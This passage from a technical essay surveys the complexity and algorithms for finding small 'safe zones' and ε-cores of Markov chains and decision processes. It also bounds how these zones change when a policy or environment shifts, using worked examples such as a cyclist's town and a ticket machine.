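### Cliques and two-step walks

Cohen and colleagues' reduction starts from the problem of finding a clique, a group of points in a network that all link directly to each other. Deciding whether a network contains a clique of k points is NP-hard, even if every point has the same number of links, d.

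Suppose a Markov chain starts at one point and follows one of its d links, chosen uniformly at random, then does the same from the next point, possibly returning to the start. The chain takes H = 2 steps, so there are d² equally likely walks from the starting point.

Take any set of k junctions that includes the start. If she stays inside it, she has at most k − 1 choices for each step, so at most (k − 1)² of the d² walks stay inside. To reach this maximum, the start needs a street to every other junction in the set, and each of those needs a street to all the others. The set is then a clique. So a set of k junctions with an escape probability of at most

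ρ = 1 − ((k − 1)/d)²

exists only if the start belongs to a clique of k junctions. Trying every junction as the start settles the question for the whole network.

For example, two towns each have six junctions, three on each side of a river, and three streets meet at every junction. In Threebridge, the junctions on each bank form a triangle, and three bridges join the triangles. In Ninebridge, every street is a bridge, and each junction is connected to all three on the opposite bank. With d = 3 and k = 3, there are nine walks, and a clique would keep four of them, so ρ = 5/9.

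| Town | Set, including the start | Walks that stay inside | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threebridge | One triangle | 4 of 9 | 5/9 |
| Ninebridge | Best set of three | 2 of 9 | 7/9 |
| Ninebridge | Two junctions on each bank | 4 of 9 | 5/9 |

Ninebridge has no triangle because every street crosses the river. So k*(5/9) is 3 in Threebridge and 4 in Ninebridge, and calculating k* shows which town contains a triangle. The per-step procedure solves the problem when H = 1, but the problem is already hard when H = 2.

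The values of ρ in this reduction can be very high. For a clique of 10 junctions in a town with 100 streets at each junction, ρ is 0.992, and a safe zone that 99% of trajectories leave is of little use. But the problem is not easier in general when ρ is small. Suppose the tourist starts in a hotel lobby. With probability 0.95 she goes to her room and stays there, and otherwise she goes to the first junction and takes her walk. Any set with an escape probability below 0.05 must contain the lobby and the room. Choosing the other k states is the same clique problem as before, with ρ = 0.05 × 0.992 = 0.0496.

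This example also shows why the factor-two algorithm can be efficient. It may stop at an escape probability of 2ρ, or 0.0992, and the lobby and the room alone achieve 0.05, so it avoids the hard part of the problem, choosing among the rare walks.

### Hardness results for similar problems

Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove a similar result for cores, the sets that a process leaves with probability below ε under every policy. Their reduction starts from the vertex cover problem, which is to choose k points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. In their decision process, the policy first picks a link. The process then moves to each end of the link with probability ε/2, and otherwise goes directly to a final state. Both ends also lead to the final state.

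A core must contain the start, the final state and every link, because for each of these some policy is certain to reach it. If the core leaves out both ends of a link, a policy that picks that link escapes with probability ε, which is just too high. Leaving out only one end reduces the probability to ε/2, which is allowed. The points in a smallest core therefore form a smallest vertex cover. In a triangle, any two points cover all three links, so the smallest core has 7 of the 8 states.

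The proof works for every fixed ε between 0 and 1, but it relies on a policy that can pick the worst link. If a fixed policy picked links at random, it would pick each one rarely, and Křetínský and Meggendorfer note that ε would have to be below 1 divided by the number of links. They left the Markov chain case open.

*Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) studies a closely related problem, finding the smallest witnessing subsystem of a Markov chain. A witnessing subsystem is a set of states inside which the process reaches a given goal with probability at least λ, where leaving the set counts as failure. The paper proves that the problem is NP-complete even in acyclic chains, which never return to an earlier state, confirming an earlier conjecture.

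Their reduction also uses cliques. The chain has one state for each point and one for each link in a network of n points. The probabilities can be set so that the process moves from the start to each point with probability 1/n, and from a point to each of its links with probability 1/n, failing otherwise. Every link leads to the goal. Since the process can enter a link from either end, k points and k(k − 1)/2 links give at most k(k − 1) routes to the goal, each with probability 1/n². They give that many only if the points form a clique. For k ≥ 3, dividing the same total number of states differently between points and links gives fewer routes.

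If every trajectory ends at the goal, a witnessing subsystem with λ = 1 − ρ is the same as a ρ-safe set. The chain above also has a failure state, but we can replace it with a sequence of more states than the set may contain. No set of the allowed size can then contain a failing trajectory, so the safe-zone problem is NP-hard in acyclic chains too. The lobby trick adds a new start state that goes straight to the goal with a suitable probability. This can bring the target to any fixed ε, which appears to settle the case that Křetínský and Meggendorfer left open.

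Tree-shaped chains, where each state has only one predecessor, are an exception. Funke and colleagues solve them efficiently by working up from the leaves. For each state and each number k, their method records the highest probability achievable with k states from that state's branch.

The ticket machine's screens form a tree. On the single-ticket branch, two screens serve all the customers. On the season-ticket branch, three screens serve all the customers and two screens serve half of them. Combining these figures and adding s₀ gives the earlier table of best sets.

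Jantsch, Piribauer and Baier (2021) show in *Witnessing Subsystems for Probabilistic Systems with Low Tree Width* that finding the smallest witnessing subsystem is NP-hard even for Markov chains that are almost trees. Their result covers chains whose states form a line of groups, with at most six states in each group and transitions only within a group or to the next one.

Their reduction starts from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two parts with equal sums. Each number becomes a group of six states, and a good subsystem keeps either the left three or the right three. Keeping the left three turns an imaginary arrow clockwise by an angle that represents the number, and keeping the right three turns it counterclockwise by the same angle. The probability of reaching the goal meets the threshold only if the arrow ends where it began, which happens only if the two parts have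 equal sums. Splitting a list is easy when the numbers are small, so this argument works only when the transition probabilities have many digits.

| Source | Process | Smallest set sought | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Markov chain, H = 2 | ρ-safe set | ρ varies with the network |
| Křetínský and Meggendorfer | Acyclic decision process, no time limit | Core | Any fixed ε |
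| Funke and colleagues | Acyclic Markov chain, no time limit | Witnessing subsystem | λ varies with the network |
| Jantsch and colleagues | Markov chain in a line of small groups, no time limit | Witnessing subsystem | λ varies with the list |

### Choosing among recorded trajectories

Finding the smallest set of states that contains 95% of the m rides in a log is the Minimum k-Union problem from the previous section. *Minimizing the Union* gives an efficient algorithm that finds a union at most about m^(1/4) times as large as the smallest one. For 10,000 rides, this factor is about 10, ignoring smaller terms, compared with 200 for the algorithm in *The Densest k-Subhypergraph Problem*.

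*Minimizing the Union* also argues that no efficient algorithm can do much better, assuming an unproven conjecture that it is hard to tell a random collection of groups from one that contains a hidden, unusually dense part. The same conjecture rules out any useful guarantee that depends only on the number of states, n. No efficient algorithm could guarantee even a factor of n^0.99, and picking rides arbitrarily already achieves a factor of n.

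The hard case behind the m^(1/4) limit requires choosing only about √m of the m groups, which would be 100 of 10,000 rides, or 1%. As with the hotel lobby, the problem can be just as hard at high coverage when some trajectories are very common. If the log also contains 188,000 copies of one short ride, a user who wants to cover 95% of all 198,000 rides needs that ride and 100 of the others, and choosing those 100 is as hard as before.

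These results need not carry over to Markov chains. The groups in Minimum k-Union can be any sets of points, but a chain's trajectories are constrained because the next state depends only on the current one. If some rides go from the market over the bridge to the park, and others go from the school over the bridge to the square, then some rides must also go from the market over the bridge to the square. Keeping the routes separate requires a different bridge state for each, which changes the sizes of the sets. An algorithm that uses this constraint might therefore do better on chains.

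Groups of two points can be represented in a chain by treating each group as a link between its points. Suppose the chain moves from the start to a point with probability proportional to that point's number of links, then follows one of those links at random. Every link is then equally likely, so a smallest ρ-safe set consists of the start and the fewest points that contain both ends of at least a share 1 − ρ of the links. *Minimizing the Union* notes that researchers think this problem is also hard to approximate.

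The log problem becomes easy if the user can accept both a larger set and more escapes. Each state s gets a number x(s) between 0 and 1, and each ride gets the lowest x(s) on its route. A linear program, which minimises a sum under linear constraints, can efficiently find the smallest total of x(s) for which the rides' numbers average at least 1 − ρ. That total is at most the size of the best set for the log, because setting x(s) to 1 in that set and 0 elsewhere meets the constraints.

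The set consists of every state with x(s) of at least 1/2. Rounding these values up to 1 and the rest down to 0 at most doubles the total, so the set is at most twice as large as the best one. Every trajectory that escapes has a number below 1/2, so at most a fraction 2ρ of trajectories escape. Finding SafeZone has the same factors of 2, but its method uses random choices.

### An integer program

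For a small known chain, a user can find the smallest set exactly with an integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let x(s) be 1 if state s is in the set and 0 if not. Let y(s, t) ≥ 0 be the probability mass that is at s at step t and has never left the set, and let pₜ(s) be the ordinary probability of being at s at step t. The program minimises Σ x(s) subject to three conditions:

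- y(s, t) ≤ pₜ(s) · x(s) for every state and step
- y(s, t) ≤ Σ y(s′, t − 1) · P(s′, s), summed over all states s′, for every state and every step t ≥ 1
- Σ y(s, H) ≥ 1 − ρ, summed over all states s

Probability mass can be only in chosen states and can arrive only from the previous step, and enough of it must remain at step H. Since x(s) is the same at every step, a state visited at several steps counts only once.

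For the ticket machine with ρ = 0.4, the smallest set is s₀, b, b₁ and b₂, as found earlier. Screens b₁ and b₂ each hold a mass of 0.3 at the last step, which adds up to exactly the required 0.6.

A solver can prove this without trying every set. It first lets each x(s) take any value from 0 to 1, which gives an ordinary linear program. The best solution sets all six to 0.6, for a total of 3.6. No real set can have a smaller total, so at least four screens are needed, and the solver can stop as soon as it finds a set of four. Without the factor pₜ(s) in the first condition, the conditions would still describe the same sets, but the lower bound would fall from 3.6 to 1.8.

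At ρ = 0.25 the lower bound is 4.5, so five screens might be enough. The solver then branches by picking a screen and considering the sets with it and the sets without it separately. Leaving out any screen loses at least 0.3 of sales, so every branch that omits one fails, and the smallest set contains all six.

Setting x(s) = 1 for every state with p(s) > ρ can reduce the search, because every ρ-safe set contains those states. Křetínský and Meggendorfer suggest a similar first step for cores. The program can still be large. For the grid with 900 squares and 300 steps, it has 900 whole-number variables and up to 270,900 masses.

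### Farkas certificates and a faster heuristic

The program is much smaller if the process always ends at a goal or a failure state and the user doesn't need a time limit. Funke and colleagues then use one number z(s) per state, subject to

z(s) ≤ P(s, goal) + Σ P(s, s′) · z(s′), summed over the other states, and z(s₀) ≥ λ

If any numbers satisfy these inequalities, the process reaches the goal with probability at least λ. Funke and colleagues call such numbers a Farkas certificate, after Farkas' lemma about linear inequalities. A user can check the certificate with simple arithmetic, without trusting the software that produced it.

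The states with z(s) > 0 form a witnessing subsystem, so finding the smallest subsystem means finding the certificate with the most zeros. If the ticket machine's last screens all lead to a completed sale, one certificate for λ = 0.6 has z(s₀) = 0.6, z(b) = z(b₁) = z(b₂) = 1 and z(a) = z(a′) = 0. The inequality for s₀ holds because 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. An integer program can find the certificate with the most zeros by adding the condition z(s) ≤ x(s) and minimising Σ x(s), as earlier researchers did for Markov chains. On the grid, the program needs only about 900 values of z(s). Ignoring the time limit would make almost no difference there, since the agent takes about 36 steps on average to reach the goal.

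For larger models, Funke and colleagues propose a heuristic that uses only linear programs:

1. Minimise the sum of all z(s).
2. Give each state a weight of 1/z(s), or a weight larger than all of these if z(s) is 0.
3. Minimise the weighted sum, and repeat from step 2 if desired.

Small positive values get large weights, so the next round tends to push them to zero. A second version of the heuristic replaces z(s) with a flow of mass through each state, like y(s, t) without the time steps.

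Neither version guarantees the smallest set, even on the ticket machine. With λ = 0.6, several solutions tie in step 1. The solver may return the four-screen certificate above or one that uses s₀, a, a′, b and b₁. In the second case, b₂ gets the largest weight, and the heuristic never gets below five screens. The flow version keeps all six screens however many rounds it runs, because it minimises total flow by sending a mass of 0.6 from s₀ and spreading it over every route.

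### How large a model can be

Funke and colleagues tested exact search and the heuristic with a limit of 30 minutes, four processor cores and 100 GB of memory. They used two kinds of Markov chain, one for anonymous web browsing and one for file transfer, and two decision processes. For the decision processes, they looked for subsystems that reach the goal with probability λ under every policy, and for subsystems that do so under at least one policy.

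| Model | States | Exact search within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two processes | 528 | Finished for one of the two policy questions |
| File transfer | 15,875 | Timed out for almost all values of λ |
| Shared data channel | 36,850 | Never finished |

The heuristic took less than five minutes on every decision process. In three of the four comparisons on these processes, its subsystems were at least as small as the best that exact search had found when time ran out. For the unfinished searches, Funke and colleagues plot the gap between the size of the best subsystem found and the proven lower bound, but they don't give numerical values.

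They also compared the heuristic with COMICS, an older tool that builds a subsystem from likely paths. COMICS slowed down as λ increased, while the heuristic's running time did not depend on λ. On the file-transfer model, one mode of COMICS reported an error at λ = 0.000021 and above, and the other ran out of memory at 0.000026.

With λ that small, the subsystem describes how a very rare event happens, so the file-transfer result is weak evidence about finding safe zones that hold 95% of trajectories. The web-browsing model is more encouraging, because relatively small subsystems were enough even when λ was close to the full probability of reaching the goal.

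A second round of the heuristic made the subsystems noticeably smaller, but further rounds helped little. After the second round, raising λ sometimes produced a smaller subsystem, so it is worth also trying slightly higher values. Any subsystem that meets a higher threshold also meets the original one.

These times come from 2019 hardware and software. SWITSS, a later tool by Jantsch, Harder, Funke and Baier, also computes small witnessing subsystems. *Witnessing subsystems for probabilistic systems with low tree width* (2021), by Jantsch and colleagues, gives an exact algorithm for chains and decision processes that split into a tree of small groups. The algorithm starts with the last groups and lists the possible choices of states in each. It discards a choice if others of the same size or smaller can do at least as well for the rest of the process. The worst-case running time is still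 exponential, but a prototype was much faster than the integer program on some models with small groups.

A search that runs out of time can still show at most how much larger a known set is than the smallest one. The user can start the solver with a set from Finding SafeZone, provided it meets the target ρ and not just 2ρ. If that set has 120 states and the solver stops after proving that at least 100 are needed, the smallest possible set has at most 20 fewer states.

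## What happens when the policy can change

An escape probability applies to one policy in one environment. When the cyclist switched from the bridge to the park, the escape probability of her old four-place zone rose from 0.19 to 0.91. Few users can assume that the policy will never change. A city's log includes riders with different habits, and a company may retrain its robots every month. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how much the policy can change.

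### Several policies in one log

Suppose commuters make 90% of the rides in a planner's log and couriers make 10%. If group i has a share wᵢ of the rides and escape probability Δᵢ(F), the log as a whole has

Δ(F) = Σ wᵢ · Δᵢ(F)

No term can be larger than the total, so if F is ρ-safe for the whole log, then

Δᵢ(F) ≤ ρ / wᵢ

With ρ = 0.05, up to half of the couriers' rides may leave the set if no commuter's ride does, because couriers make 10% of the rides and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If a group makes 5% of the rides or less, all of its rides may leave the set. A network of cycle lanes could then serve 95% of rides from door to door but none of that group's.

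The groups' shares can also change. If no group's share grows by more than a factor of r, the overall escape probability grows by at most the same factor. For example, if couriers go from 10% to 30% of rides, the overall escape probability can rise from 0.05 to 0.15.

A planner who wants to protect every group could demand an overall escape probability of at most ρ · w, where w is the smallest group's share. For the couriers, that lowers the limit from 0.05 to 0.005, which may require a much larger set. If the log records which group made each ride, she can do better by changing one step of Finding SafeZone. Before each draw, she picks any group whose escape probability is still above 2ρ and draws one of that group's rides. She stops when no such group is left.

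The earlier proof still works. Let K be the size of the smallest set that is ρ-safe for every group. Whichever group she draws from, each draw adds on average at most ρ states from outside that set and more than ρ states from inside it. With exact escape probabilities, the resulting set therefore has an expected size of at most 2K, and no group has an escape probability above 2ρ. If she ran the original algorithm separately for ten groups and merged the results, she could only guarantee an expected size of at most 20K.

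### A policy close to the old one

Suppose a single policy changes slightly. We can measure the change in each state by the total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. If the cyclist chooses the bridge 85% of the time instead of 90%, her policy at home has changed by 0.05. Let α be the largest such change in any state.

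To compare the two policies, imagine two riders who start together, one following each policy. In any state, their choices have a probability of at least 1 − α in common, so we can let them share their random numbers in such a way that they pick the same action with at least that probability. When they do, they can also share the same roadworks and arrive at the same next state. They are therefore still together after H steps with probability at least (1 − α)^H. If they never separated, either both escaped F or neither did, so

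|Δ_new(F) − Δ_old(F)| ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^H

Probability theorists call this kind of argument a coupling. The right-hand side is the earlier formula for a constant leak, with α as the leak per step. For α = 0.01 and H = 20 the limit is 0.18, so a set's escape probability could rise from 0.05 to 0.23.

This bound is often far too pessimistic, because it assumes that the policy changes by α at every step. A better one uses α(s), the change in state s, and adds it up along the way:

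|Δ_new(F) − Δ_old(F)| ≤ E[ Σ α(sₜ) ], summed over the steps that an old trajectory takes from states in F before leaving it

Only states inside F matter, since a trajectory that has left F has already escaped. For the cyclist who drops from 90% to 85%, the sum is 0.05, because she passes through home once and makes no other choice. The first bound gives 1 − 0.95³ = 0.14. The true increase in the probability of escape from her four-place zone is 0.045, from 0.19 to 0.235.

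An engineer who knows both policies' action probabilities can estimate this sum from old trajectories without running the new policy, which is useful after retraining. Many trained agents always take the highest-scoring action, and a tiny change in the scores can make such an agent switch actions in a state s, so that α(s) jumps from 0 to 1. The first bound then gives no guarantee. But if the agent switches only at a junction that 2% of its trajectories pass through, each only once, the escape probability changes by at most 0.02.

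A different limit applies when the new policy makes only small proportional changes to the action probabilities. If no action becomes more than 1% likelier, no trajectory of H steps becomes more than 1.01^H times as likely. Over 20 steps, the escape probability grows by a factor of at most 1.22, for example from 0.05 to 0.061. This limit doesn't hold if the new policy takes an action that the old one never took.

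If the decision process is known, a user can calculate the worst case exactly by working backwards, as in the sink calculation. At each step, she moves a probability of up to α from the actions with the lowest risk of escape to the action with the highest. In the cyclist's town, the bridge has a risk of 0.1 and the park a risk of 1, so moving 0.05 from the bridge to the park gives an escape probability of 0.235. With α = 0, the result is the escape probability under the old policy, and with α = 1, it is the escape probability under the worst possible policy.

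### A changed environment

The coupling also works if the policy stays the same and the transition probabilities change by at most α. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the main step in this setting. They bound the error in predicting an agent's rewards when the model of the environment is slightly off. At each step they measure the overlap between the real and modelled processes, which is the probability the two share, summed over all states. At least a fraction 1 − α of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − α)^H remains after H steps. Applying this to the two sink chains gives the same limit on the change in escape probability.

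Lobel and Parr contrast their argument with the usual one, which adds an error of α at every step. For α = 0.01, the usual bound is 0.2 at H = 20, only slightly worse than the overlap bound of 0.18. At H = 300 the usual bound is 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1, while the overlap bound is 0.95. They also show that their bound on rewards is the best possible, using an agent that stays in one state forever in one process and leaves it with probability α per step in the other. If F consists of that one state, its escape probability rises from 0 to exactly 1 − (1 − α)^H, so the bound for safe zones can't be improved either without knowing more about the process.

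Suppose the policy changes by at most α and the environment by at most β. A trajectory from before the change and one from after it can be coupled so that, if they have matched so far, they also match at the next step with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − β). With α = β = 0.01 and H = 20 steps, the escape probability changes by at most about 0.33.

The version of the bound that adds up changes along the way also applies here. Suppose the roadworks get worse and divert the cyclist to the market one time in five instead of one in ten. Her probability of reaching the bridge falls from 0.81 to 0.72, a change of 0.09 that affects her once per ride. The escape probability of the four-place zone also rises by 0.09, from 0.19 to 0.28, which is the most the bound allows.

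These limits are for planning, or for a policy that keeps changing while it runs. Once an engineer has chosen a new policy and can run it safely, she will get a much better answer by collecting a few thousand trajectories from it.

### Sets that hold for every policy

An ε-core is a set of states that a process leaves with probability below ε, whatever policy it follows. Křetínský and Meggendorfer also define an n-step ε-core, which has to meet this limit only for the first n steps. The policies include those that remember the past, so a core also covers an agent that someone retrains in the middle of a run.

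This requirement makes the set larger in the cyclist's town, where the smallest 0.2-core has six places and the smallest 0.2-safe set for the original policy has four. The core has to include the park and the canal path because a rider who always heads for the park visits both on every ride. It also has to include the bridge and the square to cover a rider who always heads for the bridge. Only the market can be left out, since no policy reaches it with a probability above 0.1.

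In general, a core can leave out only states that the environment makes unlikely. Křetínský and Meggendorfer give the example of a flight on which cosmic radiation corrupts the computer's memory with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The recovery procedure has thousands of states, but a core can omit them all because a pilot can't choose to have a memory error.

A core is still a set that the process rarely leaves. It may contain hazards, but it makes them easier to assess. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that, for any set of dangerous states, the highest probability of reaching them under any policy is less than ε above the highest probability of reaching them without leaving the core. An inspector can therefore work out the worst case inside the core, add ε, and ignore the rest of the model. If a set is not a core, this bound fails at least when the dangerous states are all the states outside the set.

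The original conference paper made the stronger claim that an accurate answer requires a core for nearly every choice of target, but the longer version withdraws it. In its counterexample, one action reaches the target with probability 0.8. The other leads to a dead end with probability 0.3, so it can reach the target with probability at most 0.7. The maximum probability of reaching the target is therefore 0.8, and we can know this without exploring the states that follow the second action.

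The same definition extends to games against an opponent. The analyst treats both players as cooperating to leave the set, so a core is a set that they can rarely leave even by working together.

### How LearnCore finds a core

Finding a smallest core is NP-hard, so Křetínský and Meggendorfer propose an algorithm, LearnCore, that looks for a small one. LearnCore needs a model that gives the possible actions in any state and the probability of each result. A log is not enough, because it doesn't show what other policies would have done. But the algorithm never needs the complete list of states, which may be too long to store.

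For each state s, LearnCore keeps an upper bound U(s) on the probability of reaching an unexplored state from s under any policy. Every bound starts at 1. The set starts with s₀, and the algorithm repeats the following steps until U(s₀) is below ε.

1. Sample a path. In each state, take the action with the highest expected U, then pick the next state s′ with probability proportional to U(s′) · P′(s, a, s′).
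2. Add every state on the path to the set.
3. Find any regions in which a policy could stay for ever, and treat each as a single state.
4. Go through the states on the path and lower each U(s) to maxₐ Σ P′(s, a, s′) · U(s′) if that is smaller than its current value.

The last step is a Bellman update, the standard operation for passing information about later states back to earlier ones. It takes the maximum over actions because trajectories must rarely leave the core even under the worst policy.

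The sampling rule in step 1 guides exploration and doesn't need to match any real agent's behavior. A next state gets a high weight only if it is likely to occur and may still lead somewhere unexplored. The first condition avoids adding states that a core could leave out, and the second avoids repeated sampling where little is left to explore.

In the cyclist's town with ε = 0.2, suppose the first path goes from home through the park and the canal path to the office. The rider stays at the office, so U(office) is 0, and the updates lower U to 0 for the canal path and the park too. U(home) stays at 1 because heading for the bridge could still lead to an unexplored place, so the next path takes that action. Nine times in ten it goes over the bridge and through the square. U(home) then falls to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the algorithm stops with the six-place core. One time in ten the path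 goes through the market instead. U(home) is then 0.9, so the algorithm continues and ends up with all seven places.

When LearnCore stops, its result is certain to be a core. Every limit is true at the start, and adding states to the set can only lower the real probabilities, so the limits stay true. Updating from true limits also gives another true limit. LearnCore will eventually stop as long as the sampling keeps returning to every state that still matters. It has no guarantee on size comparable to the factor of 2 for Finding SafeZone.

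### Regions that a core must contain whole

Step 3 is necessary because of loops. Suppose the cyclist can also ride round the square as often as she likes. The update for the square then includes the action "go round again", which leads back to the square and has an expected U of 1. The maximum therefore stays at 1 however often the algorithm repeats the update, even though riding in circles never takes her anywhere new.

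A region like this is an end component, a set of states and actions where the actions never lead out of the set and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. LearnCore ignores the actions inside the region and gives all of it the highest limit among the actions that leave it, or 0 if no action leaves. For the square, the only remaining action is riding to the office, so U is 0.

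An ε-core must contain every state of any end component that some policy can reach with probability at least ε. Within an end component, a suitable policy can travel from any state to any other with probability 1, so a policy that reaches one state can be extended to reach any other with at least the same probability. Leaving out any of these states would therefore allow an escape probability of ε or more.

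Suppose a ring road has 100 junctions and the cyclist can ride round it forever. If she can reach it with probability ε or more, every core contains all 100 junctions, even though a sensible rider would visit at most a few. In many models, such as a network protocol that restarts after each session or a chemical reaction that can run in both directions, the whole process is one end component, so the only core is the complete model.

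### A time limit, and what happens after it

A time limit helps with such models. Suppose the aeroplane now flies back and forth forever. A memory error is certain to happen eventually, so a core must include the recovery procedure. If recovery can fail, the aeroplane is also certain to crash eventually, and flying well has the same long-run result as crashing on purpose. But a memory error is extremely unlikely within 100 steps, so a 100-step core can leave out the recovery procedure.

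To find an n-step core, the algorithm needs a separate upper bound on the probability of escape for each number of remaining steps. To save memory, Křetínský and Meggendorfer store the bound only for every fifth number of steps. For the numbers in between, they use the bound stored for the next higher number, which works because more time can only make escape more likely. This overestimates the risk, and the errors can add up and keep the algorithm from ever stopping, so their program regularly recalculates the exact values.

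The definition of an n-step core guarantees nothing about step n + 1, when the process could be certain to leave. Křetínský and Meggendorfer therefore also calculate a finished core's highest escape probability over longer horizons, and call the resulting curve the core's stability.

Two 100-step cores each had an escape probability below one in a million at 100 steps, but their escape probabilities differed greatly after that. In a model of a wireless network, where the core contained about a tenth of the 345,000 states, the escape probability rose between about 200 and 400 steps and then stayed at about 1.7%, even over 10,000 steps. In the cell-cycle model, it kept rising and reached about 5.5% after 500 additional steps.

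A stable core can also save time on other questions. One can bound the probability that a process reaches some target within 1,000 steps by calculating it twice inside the core, first assuming that every escape misses the target and then that every escape hits it. The true value lies between the two results. For the cell cycle, with a limit of 0.001 instead of one in a million, a 200-step core gave accurate bounds on a 1,000-step question in 3 seconds, including the time to build the core, compared with 62 seconds for the complete model.

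### How large cores are in practice

Křetínský and Meggendorfer tested their algorithms on one processor core with 8 GB of memory and a 15-minute time limit. The table gives the number of states and the construction time for ε = 0.000001.

| Model | Complete model | Core | 100-step core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning network addresses | 3.0 million (77 s) | 706 (1 s) | 1,036 (1 s) |
| One-way flight | 10,208 (1 s) | 6 (under 1 s) | 6 (under 1 s) |
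| Return flights | 20,413 (1 s) | Timed out | 33 (under 1 s) |
| File transfer | 261,323 (8 s) | 1,437 (1 s) | 1,336 (under 1 s) |
| Wireless network | 345,000 (8 s) | 345,000 (74 s) | 35,998 (46 s) |
| Cell cycle | 431,101 (18 s) | Timed out | 11,465 (4 s) |

File transfer, like the cell cycle, involves no choices, so its core is simply a safe zone of a Markov chain.

The best results come from models with many unlikely states. The file-transfer model has 261,323 states when it allows up to 1,000 retries for each piece of the file, and 2,933 when it allows only 10. The core has 1,437 states in both cases because long series of failures are rare. For a one-way flight with a much larger recovery procedure, the complete model did not fit into memory, but LearnCore still found a core of six states.

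The algorithm does not always return the smallest possible core. For the network-address model, it returned a 100-step core with 1,036 states, but one with at most 706 states exists because any core is also a 100-step core.

The return flights show a weakness of the method. A guided path almost never enters the recovery procedure, since the chance per trip is one in ten billion. When a path does enter it, the update passes back to the ordinary flight only a ten-billionth of what the algorithm learned. Křetínský and Meggendorfer point out that standard methods for calculating such probabilities are slow on this model for the same reason.

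They also ran the algorithms on 215 configurations from the benchmark collection of PRISM, a widely used model checker, and the results were much less favourable. When LearnCore finished and the complete model could also be built, cores contained 75% of the states on average. The 100-step cores contained 52%, and the 10-step cores 15%. On 42% of the configurations, PRISM could build the complete model but LearnCore failed to find a core in time. The reverse happened on 7%. Guided sampling helped, as a version that followed the plain transition probabilities failed on 61%.

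Only 6 of the 20 model families showed any reduction without a time limit, counting a failed search as no reduction. Most of the others either form a single end component or use randomness only for a few decisions with large probabilities. In one model of a shared data channel, for instance, only the length of a waiting time is random, and no outcome is much rarer than one in ten. Křetínský and Meggendorfer expect better results on models that include hardware failures and sensor noise, which add many rare events.

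If a core is too large, an engineer can rule out some actions and compute the core again. In the cyclist's town, forbidding the route through the park shrinks the smallest 0.2-core from six places to four. The smaller core holds for every policy that avoids that route, so the agent must be prevented from taking it.

### Choosing the policy to make the set small

A designer who is free to choose the policy can also choose one that gives a smaller zone. Cohen and colleagues pose the open problem of finding a policy with a small ρ-safe set, given a decision process and a small ρ. The learner may or may not know the transition probabilities.

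A small set can't be the only goal, because a cyclist who never leaves home has a safe zone of one place with an escape probability of 0. The policy also has to earn a good reward. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing its reward inside the zone with the best reward that any policy can achieve. If the two are close, the designer needs instructions only for the states in the zone. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1. A trajectory that stays inside earns as much as before, and one that escapes loses at most H, so confining a policy to its ρ-safe set lowers its expected reward by at most ρH. For ρ = 0.05 and H = 20, that is a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 20.

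On the grid of 900 squares, comparing the policy that goes right first with the one that returns to the middle row first shows how much changing the policy can help.

| | Right first | Middle row first |
|---|---|---|
| Set in the experiment | 250 squares (28%) | About 126 squares (14%) |
| Coverage of test trajectories | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Band of complete rows that covers about 97% | 240 squares | 90 squares |

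The last row of the table comes from the drift probability, not from the experiment. An agent that goes right first lets its drifts add up, so its trajectories spread across many rows of the grid. An agent that corrects each drift immediately rarely gets more than two rows below the middle. All three procedures that Cohen and colleagues tested reached the coverage in the table with the middle-row policy, so the policy mattered more than the procedure on this grid.

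The middle-row policy keeps the agent in a smaller zone and is almost as fast as going right first, although Cohen and colleagues describe it as slower. They reason that going right first takes advantage of the lowest row, where the agent can't drift any further down. But that row is so far from the start that fewer than one trajectory in 10,000 reaches it. Everywhere else, both policies bring the agent one square closer to the goal with probability 0.9 and take it one square further away with probability 0.1. The average gain is 0.8 squares per step, so both need about 29/0.8 = 36 steps. The middle-row policy would be noticeably slower on a grid with fewer rows, or on one where correcting a drift takes longer.

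For known models, the witnessing subsystems of Funke and colleagues come close to the open problem. If every policy eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, a subsystem that works under every policy for a λ just above 1 − ε is an ε-core. A subsystem that needs only one suitable policy lets the designer choose the policy and the set together. In *Minimal witnesses for probabilistic timed automata* (2020), a subsystem can omit actions as well as states, and omitting actions is a way of choosing a policy.

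The certificate for this version has one number y(s, a) for each state and action. These numbers describe a flow that starts with 1 at s₀. No state may send out more than it receives, and at least λ must reach the goal. The states with positive flow form the set, and the policy takes each action in proportion to its share of the flow out of the state. With λ = 0.95 in the cyclist's town, the whole flow can go through the park and the canal path, so four places are enough, counting home and the office. Under her original policy, a 0.05-safe set needs all seven.

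Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard because it is already NP-hard for Markov chains, which are decision processes with only one action per state. Reaching a goal is only one kind of reward, and a designer may want more from a policy than a high chance of reaching it. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) could help here, because it extends certificates and witnesses to several objectives at once.

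None of this solves the problem for a learner who doesn't know the model. Repeatedly finding a safe zone for the current policy and retraining the agent with a penalty for leaving it can get stuck. If the cyclist started with her four-place zone at ρ = 0.2, she would learn always to head for the bridge to avoid the penalty. Roadworks would still divert her to the market on 10% of rides, so a target of 0.05 would require a fifth place. She would never discover that the park route needs only four places and has no escapes, because she would be penalized every time she tried it. A brief search of papers up to October 2026 found no algorithm with a guarantee for choosing the policy and the set together in an unknown environment.

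## Safe zones and safe exploration

An agent has to try new actions to learn, and some of them may damage it or hurt someone. Safe exploration is the study of how to learn without entering states that violate a stated safety requirement. Researchers in this field also look for "safe sets", but these contain the states the agent is allowed to visit, whether or not it usually does, so they can be very different from safe zones.

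### A safe zone with a trap in it

Suppose a cleaning robot starts each run at its dock and drives into the hall. From there it goes to the kitchen on 60% of runs, to a sunken conservatory on 30% and to the patio on 10%. It drives back to the dock from the kitchen or the patio. It can't climb the step out of the conservatory, so it stays there until someone carries it out. Nothing in these places can damage the robot.

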